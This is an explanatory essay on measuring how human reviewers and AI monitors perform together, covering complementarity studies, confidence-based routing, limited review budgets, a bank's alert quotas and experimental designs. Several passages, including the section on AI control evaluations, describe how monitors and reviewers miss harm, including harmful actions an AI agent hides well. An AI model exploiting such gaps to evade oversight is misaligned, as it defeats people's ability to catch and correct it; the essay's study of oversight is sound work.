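A monitor can mislead reviewers on some items and still improve their decisions overall. Whether it is worth having both depends on what the pair is compared with, and two standards are easy to confuse. A pair that does better than the human alone shows augmentation, meaning that the AI helps the person, but the AI might do even better by itself. Complementarity, also called synergy, is a stricter standard that requires the pair to do better than either one alone. If a doctor's accuracy rises from 70% to 80% with help from an AI that scores 90% by itself, there is augmentation but no complementarity.

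Whether the pair does better also depends on how misses are weighed against false alarms. In the running example, the gate stops less harm than the monitor alone would, but it blocks far fewer harmless actions. It does better than the monitor alone unless a missed harm is more than about 35 times as bad as a wrongly blocked action. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of one way of working, on one task and one dataset. Most of the research in this section measures accuracy, which treats misses and false alarms as equally bad.

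### What the experiments found on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments provided 370 usable comparisons, each expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

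On average, the pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The review's preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reports signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone but not in the other, so the benefit to people may be somewhat smaller than 0.64.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. One research team had tested different tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI, and got these results on two of them.

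| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a human reviewer does when a monitor only gives advice. In this arrangement, the pair does well only if the person knows when to overrule the AI. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

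A person who is less accurate than the AI will also lower its score if they settle disagreements with it by guessing. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The AI's lead of 18 points on hotel reviews means that, in every 100 reviews, it is right in 18 more of the disagreements than the person is.

A person who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the pair's results. In a question-answering contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone answered just over a third of the questions correctly, but teams of people and AI models reached 81.7%. Choosing the best AI answer to each question with hindsight would have given about 75%. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI responses, so people rarely overruled the models, but they did so well enough to raise the teams' score.

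The type of task also mattered. When pairs chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does with a flag, they fell short of the better party by 0.27. When pairs created something, such as text or an image, they beat the better party by 0.19, though not by a statistically significant margin. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly change the average.

These experiments are old, and few of them used generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse newer experiments, all with generative AI. As of October 2026, the pattern was much the same. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The agents may have made errors that the small human audits did not find. The 0.35 figure also comes from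 only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the 0.53 figure, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Without that test, an experiment can show that AI helps people but can't show whether people improve on the AI's own performance.

Human-AI pairs came closer to outperforming both the human alone and the AI alone when each handled different parts of the task. This result is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the task may also differ from the others in other ways.

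### Little chance to learn

The poor average may partly reflect the design of the experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 trials. Only 10 of the 74 told participants whether their answers were right, so in most studies people had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

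Pairs beat the better party by an estimated 0.12 when they had feedback and fell short by 0.17 when they didn't, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The contrast was stronger when the AI explained its answers. Pairs with explanations but no feedback fell short by 0.31. Pairs with both were ahead by 0.30, but that estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. Explanations may help mainly when feedback lets people learn whether to believe them.

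No study in the set varied feedback alone, so feedback may not be the cause. If it is, many oversight pipelines share the experiments' weakness, because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag usually hears nothing more about it unless the item was a seeded case.

### Sending the least certain items to people

A human and an AI can also divide the items between them, so that nobody has to decide when to overrule the AI. In confidence-based routing, the AI's verdict stands when its confidence is high, and people judge the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on a task where the AI was better than people overall.

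The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each one, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority, and this share was a fairly good guide to how often the rater was right.

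475 online workers rated the same sentences without AI help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of the sentences. The AI was right on 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, however, the human raters were more accurate than the AI. The figures for the other 1,638 sentences can be calculated from the published ones.

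| Who decides | 1,638 more confident items | 280 least confident items | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People, by majority vote | 82% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI on the confident items, people on the rest | 92% | 71.3% | 89.3% |

Using people's verdicts on the 280 sentences gave about 30 more correct answers than the AI alone, raising overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The combination showed complementarity because it was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. The paper's appendix gives the human majority vote's accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but that is still below the AI's.

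The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the measured gain is probably somewhat inflated. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so this choice is unlikely to account for the whole gain. A company would do better to set its threshold on separate labelled items. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method for this that uses experts' evaluations of AI answers to decide which to release and which to escalate, while limiting the error rate among those released.

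### What to show the people who decide

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the items it was weak on. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences. The approximate figure is derived from the published ones.

| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
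|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. The two effects almost cancelled out, and the small overall gain was not statistically significant. If the earlier formula is applied to all errors, not just missed harm, *t* rose from about 0.10 to 0.41. Raters also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong if they saw a verdict with only a confidence score. A verdict by itself had no clear harmful effect, which suggests that raters over-relied on verdicts when something else seemed to support them.

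Routing makes this over-reliance more harmful. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, compared with 12% of the full set, so its reasoning often led to the wrong answer. A rater who always followed the AI would have scored 60.5%, less than raters achieved alone. The evidence could still help when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because the quotations were genuine and raters had to reach their own verdict. Only the group with search results and evidence did significantly better overall than the group without help.

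Two other remedies did not work. Showing one group the AI's arguments for both possible verdicts avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

The evidence looked even more useful in a larger follow-up. This time, 264 raters saw the search results and evidence, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. When the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unassisted raters. But this round was open to people from the earlier ones, so some raters had more practice.

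In the next round, raters from the same pool, now more experienced, judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without AI, up from 75.1% at the start. Routing the lowest-confidence items to them gave 90.3% accuracy without assistance and 90.5% with the evidence. Much of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice rather than the AI's help.

On the 280 sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters. Seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, reduced their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to the raters' greater skill. Someone who has learned to find and weigh sources has less need for the ones the AI selects, but a wrong verdict can still lead them away from a right answer. The researchers did not assign practice at random, so this explanation is untested. Still, a company that tests an assistant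 on new reviewers could be wrong about its effect on the same people a few months later.

### What has to be true for routing to work

Routing helps only if the AI and the people make different errors and there is a way to tell in advance which is more likely to be right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) expresses this mathematically, using the correlation between their errors and how well each one's confidence tracks its accuracy. Both conditions held in Jain and colleagues' study. As the AI's confidence fell, its accuracy dropped faster than people's did, so people were more accurate on the items where the AI's confidence was low.

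*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect on a wider range of questions, including some about whether an AI was behaving deceptively. The results exclude one set of questions that was too easy for the AI model, GPT-5-mini. On the rest, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of online workers was right 49.9% of the time. Routing by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952. The study was far too small to establish a difference of that size.

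People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78% accuracy. The same figures imply that the model was right and people wrong on about 28%. A rule that sends questions to people therefore has to pick out the 8.9% without including too many of the 28%. The model's confidence could not separate the two groups, because it was similar whether its answers were right or wrong.

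On the deception questions, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. These questions included some of the tasks where people's errors differed most from the model's. In one set, people noticed attempts at social manipulation while the model detected technical threats. In another, people spotted signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model found sabotage hidden in routine operations. The routing rule relied on confidence, so it could not make use of these complementary abilities. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for better signals, such as probes of the model's internal activity. Experts might also have done better than the online workers.

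An AI company can reasonably treat a monitor score near the threshold as a sign of low confidence. A gate sends reviewers everything above the threshold, whereas routing by confidence would send them items from both sides, so they could find some of the items the monitor narrowly missed. The company could also act automatically on the flags with the highest scores, so that no reviewer could wrongly dismiss them. But neither change would help if closeness to the threshold did not indicate which items people judge more accurately than the monitor.

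### Combining separate answers

A company can combine the monitor's and the human reviewer's answers instead of choosing one of them for each item. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined answers this way using 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians. Five language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. Each physician or model could rank several diagnoses by likelihood.

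To combine the lists, the researchers gave each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on a separate set of cases, then added up the results for each diagnosis. The physicians did not see the models' answers, so those answers could not influence their judgement.

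Adding one physician to any of the models improved its accuracy, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. The models also listed the correct diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases where a physician had not.

Also, when a physician and a model were both wrong, they often named different diseases, because there are thousands of possible diagnoses. Correct answers therefore accumulated points faster than any single wrong one. A yes-or-no verdict on a flag lacks this advantage, because a reviewer and a monitor who are both wrong always give the same verdict. Combining answers might work better if reviewers and monitors also had to state what an agent had done wrong.

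The gain may be smaller in hospitals. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit for clinical practice. Newer models would also leave fewer errors for physicians to correct.

For yes-or-no decisions, disagreement can show which items need another look. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a rule in which a person and an AI judge each item separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides, much like breast screening workflows. They simulated the rule using existing judgements from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. The rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, and by 4.45 percentage points when the data were pooled.

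The rule worked better because people who saw the advice usually kept their own first answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people who saw its advice rejected it 80% of the time, whereas the second person disagreed with the AI only 47% of the time. The rule still did better overall because the AI was right on 77% of all items. It would be less suitable for a type of harm that the monitor usually gets wrong.

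It also requires more work, because 22% to 49% of items needed a second person. Doing better than an adviser does not by itself show complementarity. In datasets where people with AI advice had done worse than the AI alone, the rule narrowed the gap. The rule does help separate the person's performance from the AI's, because nobody sees the AI's answer before judging. Once the correct answers are known, the first person's records give an error rate that the AI has not influenced.

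### What a routing gain reveals about each part

The gain over the AI alone has a simple formula:

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items).

In the Google DeepMind study, the gain is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. A positive gain shows that people were more accurate than the AI on the items they received, but not how accurate either was. The gain would also be 1.6 points if people scored 95% on those items and the AI scored 84.2%. It also doesn't show how people would do on the other items, where they were clearly worse than the AI in this study.

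A change in the gain does not show which part changed. As the raters gained practice, the gain over the AI from routing to unassisted people rose from 1.6 points to 2.6, although the AI was the same. If Google DeepMind had improved the AI on the 280 sentences until it matched people's 71.3%, the gain from sending those sentences to people would have disappeared, and someone who saw only the gain might wrongly conclude that human review had become worse.

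A gain near zero is just as ambiguous, because people may have had nothing to add or may have had the right answers to items that the rule never sent them. Xu and colleagues could tell the difference because both parties had answered every question. Only the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so they could have added that much, but the rule gained just 0.4 points from them. The routing rule, rather than the people, accounts for most of that gap.

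Routing also doesn't correct the AI's confident errors. The AI in the Google DeepMind study made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. Even if people had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5%. Harmful actions that an AI agent hides well would probably cause such errors. Jain and colleagues could count the confident errors only because they had correct answers for all 1,918 sentences.

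## What a limited review budget does to the measurements

So far, the reviewer in the running example has had time to look at all 1,089 flags. Some real queues are about that short, such as OpenAI's, but people at Anthropic read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts its monitors flag each week. When the review budget is smaller than the queue, harm can get through in a third place, among flagged items that nobody reviewed.

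Suppose the company can afford 300 reviews. The reviewer starts with the highest-scoring flags and works down, and the top 300 include 60 of the 90 harmful actions the monitor flagged. The reviewer still upholds 70% of real flags, which stops 42 harmful actions.

| What happened to the 100 harmful actions | Number |
|---|---|
| Scored below the monitor's threshold | 10 |
| Flagged but not reviewed | 30 |
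| Reviewed but dismissed | 18 |
| Stopped | 42 |

The catch rate at a fixed budget is the share of all harmful items caught when people can review only a set number. For the monitor, a harmful item counts as caught if it reaches the reviewer, and its catch rate at 300 reviews is 60%. Multiplying this by the reviewer's 70% catch rate gives 42% for the pipeline. When the reviewer had time to check every flag, the monitor's catch rate was 90% and the pipeline's was 63%.

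The split between the first two rows depends on the company's threshold. If the company raised it until the monitor flagged only 300 actions, the 30 unreviewed actions would become unflagged. The monitor's measured catch rate would fall from 90% to 60%, although every action's score was unchanged and the pipeline still stopped 42. Lowering the threshold would not help either, because newly flagged actions would join the end of a queue that the reviewer never finishes. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by measuring the share of all wrong answers that nobody reviews, flagged or not. In the example, that share is 40%.

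Harm that was flagged but not reviewed is much easier to measure than harm below the threshold. The 789 unreviewed flags include 30 harmful actions, so a random sample of 100 should contain about four and has only a 2% chance of containing none. Even 2,000 checks of unflagged actions would probably miss all 10 harmful actions among them. The 100 extra reviews equal a third of the budget, but the company would not need to repeat them every time.

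### More reviews or better reviews

The company could train its reviewer or pay for more reviews.

| Change | Harmful actions reviewed | Reviewer's catch rate | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70% | 42 |
| Better reviewer, 300 reviews | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Every flag reviewed with the same care | 90 | 70% | 63 |
| Every flag reviewed with less care | 90 | 45% | 40 or 41 |

Reviewing every flag stops the most harm if review quality holds up, but the first 300 reviews stop one harmful action for every 7 reviews, while the other 789 stop one for every 38. If the added load lowers the reviewer's catch rate below about 47%, the pipeline stops less harm than it did with 300 reviews.

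The 45% figure is invented, but a large decline is plausible if the company asks for more reviews without paying for more time. At ten minutes each, 300 reviews take 50 hours. Spending the same 50 hours on 1,089 flags leaves less than three minutes for each. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each needs. When the load exceeds the time available, reviewers skip some items or review each less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when examiners get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

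Hiring enough people to keep the ten minutes would avoid the decline, but the workload may keep growing. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years.

Traffic growth also changes the catch rate at a fixed budget. If traffic doubles and the mix of actions stays the same, 300 reviews cover only the share of the ranking that 150 did before. If the top 150 used to hold 40 of the 100 harmful actions, the top 300 now hold 80 of 200. The monitor's catch rate at 300 reviews has fallen from 60% to 40%, although neither the monitor nor the reviewer has changed.

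### Why the top of the queue matters

Under a tight budget, a monitor's value depends on which flags it ranks highest. If the reviewer picked 300 of the 1,089 flags at random, they would see about 25 harmful actions and stop 17. With the monitor's ranking, they stop 42. A better ranking of the same flags could increase that number. If the monitor's scores followed the bell curves assumed earlier, the top 300 would hold about 78 harmful actions and the reviewer would stop about 55. The monitor's catch rate and false alarm rate at the threshold would still be 90% and 1%, so those two figures don't show how well a monitor will perform under a budget.

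Which of two monitors performs better can also depend on the review budget. Suppose a second monitor also raises 1,089 flags but catches only 80 harmful actions, 70 of them among its 300 highest-scoring flags. This could happen if it gave very high scores to the kinds of harm it could detect and low scores to everything else.

| Harmful actions stopped by a 70% reviewer | 300 reviews | 1,089 reviews |
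|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 42 | 63 |
| Second monitor | 49 | 56 |

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) found a real case in which overall ranking quality was a poor guide to performance under a small budget. They compared two ways of finding a language model's wrong answers to maths problems: the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, and a probe trained on the model's internal activity. They measured overall ranking quality by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

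For Qwen2.5, self-judgement had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858), but the difference could be due to chance. If reviewers could check only 5% of the 1,319 answers, they would see about 43 of the 107 wrong answers using the probe and 33 using self-judgement. At a 20% budget, there was no clear difference. The probe's advantage also depended on suitable training data. Probes trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another, with some model settings also changed, ranked answers less well than self-judgement in five of six comparisons.

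AUROC can hide such differences because, as Gulati and Wunder prove, it reflects the catch rate averaged over every possible budget, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything. In the running example, 300 reviews cover 0.3% of the 100,000 actions. Even if one monitor caught everything within that range and the other caught nothing, the range would add only about 0.003 to the difference between their AUROCs.

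### What kinds of harm reach the reviewer

A monitor can achieve a high catch rate at a fixed review budget by catching mostly one kind of harm. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) compared software that ranks accounting entries for auditors to check. In a company ledger of about 280,000 entries with five kinds of planted anomaly, three detectors each put an average of 98 anomalies in their top 100. At least 95 of the 98 were of the same kind, entries to an account the company had never used. Another detector found only about a third as many anomalies, but they were more varied, so an auditor worried about several kinds of fraud might prefer it.

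Retraining a detector on reviewers' labels may not solve this. On a public test ledger with eight kinds of anomaly, Gronewald and colleagues retrained a detector after each batch of simulated reviews. It found 68 anomalies per 100 reviews, compared with 40 without retraining, but it found an average of only 3.0 kinds, compared with 2.7. The labels came from the entries the detector ranked highest, so it mostly learned more about the kinds it already found.

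Dividing the review budget between different monitors may widen the range of cases people review. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested three ways of choosing which security alerts to escalate, using 74,909 alerts that analysts had labelled. The methods favoured largely different groups of alerts. But when the budget is divided, people see less of each monitor's ranking, including the best one's.

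The ranking can also affect how often reviewers succeed. Park and colleagues created 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. They compared ranking by suspicion alone with a ranking that also considered how serious and how correctable each error was. Both filled almost all 144 places with wrong answers, but only about 43 of the errors chosen by the first ranking were correctable from the available evidence, compared with 102 for the second. Fixed rules decided what was correctable, and no human reviewers took part. If people also find some harms easier to confirm than others, part of a reviewer's catch rate is due to the monitor's ranking. But favouring easy cases can leave some kinds of error unreviewed. In one detailed run, the second ranking selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding.

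### A bank that fitted its alerts to its staff

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, and they typically use software to raise alerts and investigators to judge them. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, describes how U.S. Bank limited its alerts to match its staff of about 30 investigators. One monitoring tool's monthly quota fell from 1,500 alerts in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate.

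The bank missed some cases because they fell below its alert thresholds and others because nobody reviewed the alerts. In June 2013, the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, a count that may include duplicates. Investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

For several years, the bank also had investigators review a sample of transactions just below the cut-offs to see what its limits excluded. In the year to November 2011, about half of the sampled transactions led to a suspicious activity report. Investigators recognised these cases when they saw them, so the bank was missing them for lack of capacity rather than skill. Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had nobody to investigate the extra alerts, and it stopped the tests in April 2012.

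In 2013, a new compliance officer ordered an end to the quota on the first tool, and the bank replaced it with a score threshold chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. Anyone who saw only the threshold could have mistaken this staffing limit for a judgement about risk.

A later review, covering mainly six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led the bank to file 1,528 late reports on $318 million of suspicious activity. A suspicious activity report does not prove a crime. The 50% rate also applies only to transactions just below the cut-offs, which were probably more suspicious than those further down, so it can't be applied to everything the bank didn't review.

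Bowel cancer screening programmes make a similar trade openly. They measure blood in a stool sample and offer a colonoscopy to people above a cut-off. *Socioeconomic differences in participation and diagnostic yield* reports that the Dutch programme raised its cut-off from 15 to 47 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram in 2014, partly because more people than expected took part and tested positive. *Evidence-Based Selection on the Appropriate FIT Cut-Off Point in CRC Screening Programs* estimates that a programme able to meet only 90% of the demand for colonoscopies would have to raise its cut-off from 20 to 25 micrograms and would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at the lower one. The loss is this small because people just above the cut-off are less likely to have cancer than those with higher results. At U.S. Bank, by contrast, about half the sampled cases just beyond the limit were worth reporting,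 so the limit caused a much greater loss.

### When flags arrive over time

Choosing the top 300 flags requires waiting until every flag has arrived. In live monitoring, an early false alarm can use up a review that could have gone to a later, more serious flag. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) replayed an intrusion detector's output in time order with a limit of ten alerts. The limit discarded both alerts that pointed to a real attack, because earlier alerts had filled the queue. A higher limit recovered them. That result comes from only one attack, and in another test a limit of ten kept both attacks while a limit of five missed both.

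Some items also have to be reviewed before a deadline. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud checks on Brazil's instant payment system, calibrated with central bank data. A suspicious payment waits up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night for an analyst, then goes through if nobody has decided. With six analysts and a fixed alert threshold, 2% of alerts expired unreviewed. With three analysts, 77% did, and the share of fraud stopped before payment, measured by value, fell from 57% to 24%. Even with the full team, 52% of alerts expired when staff hours were spread evenly over the day instead of following the busy periods.

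A second rule raised the alert threshold as the queue grew. With three analysts, only 12% of its alerts expired, and it stopped 40% of fraud before payment. How the two rules compared depended on the number of analysts available to review alerts. With three, they lost about the same share of the fraud value, 32% under the fixed rule and 31% under the second. With six, the fixed rule lost 12% and the second lost 22%, partly because the fixed rule also blocked the most suspicious payments automatically.

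If a company records only that nobody acted on an alert, it can't tell whether the alert expired unopened or an analyst dismissed it. The fall from 57% to 24% could then look like a decline in the analysts' judgement. To separate the two kinds of miss, the company has to record which alerts somebody opened.

### The same rule can produce very different queues

Small changes to a monitored system can also change how many items reach human reviewers. In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of AI in public services, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. The eight configurations tested differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning before the answer. Their accuracy, judged against human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied a hypothetical confidence-based routing rule that would send answers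 with confidence scores below 0.99 to a person. The rule flagged 0.9% of answers in one configuration and 41.0% in another.

| | Standard configuration | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Share flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on unflagged answers | 83.6% | 68.7% |

These figures imply that reviewers would see about 65% of the wrong answers in the standard configuration but less than 2% with step-by-step reasoning. The difference may come from where Yorke's procedure reads the score, rather than from reasoning making the model overconfident. The procedure reads the score at one position in the output, and when the model reasons first, that position may come before the final answer. But a public body using the same procedure would have the same problem, and measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal it. The study did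 not test what human reviewers would decide.

Sending reviewers a fixed share of the answers, starting with the lowest-scoring, would keep their workload stable but would not make the scores better at finding errors. The limit also has to apply to all the monitors combined. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that make payments, found that seven detectors each set to a 10% review budget would together send 47% of cases to review.

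### Assuming an error-free auditor

AI control evaluations, which test safeguards against a model assumed to be uncooperative, also fix a human audit budget. If an evaluation assumes the auditor makes no errors, its result is an upper bound on what a real auditor would achieve. In the running example, an error-free reviewer with 300 reviews would stop 60 harmful actions, while the actual reviewer stops 42.

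In the results from Gulati and Wunder and from Gronewald and colleagues, an error also counts as found once it is among the reviewed items, so they measure what the monitor delivers to a reviewer. To estimate what a pipeline would stop, a company has to multiply these results by the reviewer's catch rate on those items.

That step can change which monitor looks better. With 300 reviews, the second monitor described earlier delivers 70 harmful actions and the first delivers 60, so the second is better if the reviewer makes no mistakes. But suppose its 70 are harder to recognise, and the reviewer upholds only 55% of them, compared with 70% of the first monitor's 60. The pipeline then stops 38 or 39 harmful actions with the second monitor and 42 with the first. A company choosing between the two would need to measure the reviewer's catch rate separately on each monitor's queue.

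## Experiments that test each part and the combination

The most direct way to separate a monitor's performance from a reviewer's is an experiment with three arms. In the first, the monitor judges a set of items alone. In the second, reviewers judge them without the monitor's output, and in the third, reviewers judge them with it. Each arm gets the same items or a random share of them. People outside the three arms decide which items are harmful, because an arm that supplied the labels would appear more accurate than it is.

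Suppose a company tests its monitor as an adviser and gets these results.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90% | 5% |
| Reviewers alone | 60% | 2% |
| Reviewers with the monitor | 80% | 2% |

Comparing the bottom two rows shows that the monitor raises reviewers' catch rate by 20 points with no extra false alarms. Comparing the top and bottom rows shows that reviewers lower the monitor's false alarm rate by three points but also lower its catch rate by a net ten points.

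Without the monitor-alone arm, the company would see catches rise from 60% to 80% but would not know that its reviewers were letting through harm the monitor had caught. Without the reviewer-alone arm, it could not tell how much of the remaining 20% the reviewers would have missed anyway. Without the combined arm, it would have to guess how people respond to flags. If it assumed that errors were independent and that reviewers kept every correct flag, it would predict a catch rate of 96%, when the actual rate is 80%.

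For a gate, "reviewers alone" can mean two things. Reviewers can judge the flagged items without knowing that the monitor flagged them, in which case the comparison isolates the effect of the flag. They can also read unfiltered traffic, which takes far more work but measures the whole effect of the gate, including the higher rate of harm in the flagged queue.

### When to show the flag

Reviewers can record a judgement before they see the flag and then revise it. This isolates the flag's effect on a decision already made, with little random variation because the same person judges the same item minutes apart. It requires one extra judgement per item. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes document-review software that hides the AI's evaluation until the person has finished their own, but doesn't test whether this improves accuracy.

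*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, describes two biases in this design. Readers get extra time with each case when they see the marks, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. They may also be less willing to report findings at first because they know the marks are coming, which exaggerates the benefit. The FDA suggests withholding the marks for a random fraction of cases and telling readers which cases only after they have committed to an answer, so that any first judgement might be the final one.

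If reviewers normally see flags from the start, the experiment should show the flags from the start too. In a crossover design, reviewers judge half the items with flags and half without, then swap the two halves in a later session. Any general difference between the sessions cancels out. The design isolates the effect of working with flags throughout, but each reviewer must read every item twice, and people's judgements vary from day to day. Reviewers may also remember items, so the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions.

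Both designs usually take place outside normal work. To measure how flags affect real decisions, a company can withhold them at random, so that items with and without visible flags differ only by chance. In a gate, the company must still send items with withheld flags to a reviewer, or nobody will look at them. The reviewer may miss harm that a flag would have helped them catch, so a second check has to follow. Reviewers who know that some flags are missing may also search unflagged items more carefully than usual, which makes them seem less reliant on the monitor than they are. Announcing when the monitor is off avoids this bias, but it measures how people work without a monitor instead of how they react when a working monitor doesn't flag an item.

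A company can also run the monitor silently, recording its scores while reviewers work without seeing them. The monitor and the reviewers then judge the same real items independently, which lets the company measure how far their errors overlap. This design does not test the combination, and reviewers get no help from the monitor during the test, which matters more if the monitor is already in use than if it is new. Labelling only the items flagged by the monitor or a reviewer would also introduce verification bias.

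### Deliberately wrong flags

In all these designs the monitor makes its own mistakes, and it tends to make them on confusing items that reviewers also find hard. An experimenter can remove this correlation by randomly assigning correct output to some items and wrong output to others. The two groups of items are then equally hard on average, so any difference in the reviewers' errors comes from the output. Beck and colleagues used a similar principle when they planted emissions figures.

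If half the flags in the experiment are wrong, reviewers may learn to distrust them, so the experiment's error rate should stay close to the monitor's own. The company also has to weight the results by how often the monitor errs in actual use. The FDA advises against choosing test cases based on how the device performed on them, and a set chosen that way would give a wrong estimate of the average effect.

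In live use, a planted "no concern" verdict could let a harmful action through, and a planted flag could stop legitimate work, so it is safer to attach wrong output only to seeded cases or copies of old items. If a company does use live items, the monitor's true verdict should still be enforced without the reviewer seeing it, so that a dangerous action remains blocked whatever the reviewer decides. Someone outside the review team should correct the record right after each decision, and live items involving the most severe kinds of harm should be excluded.

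### A trial in a Wisconsin court

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial that randomly withheld an algorithm's advice in real court cases. After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

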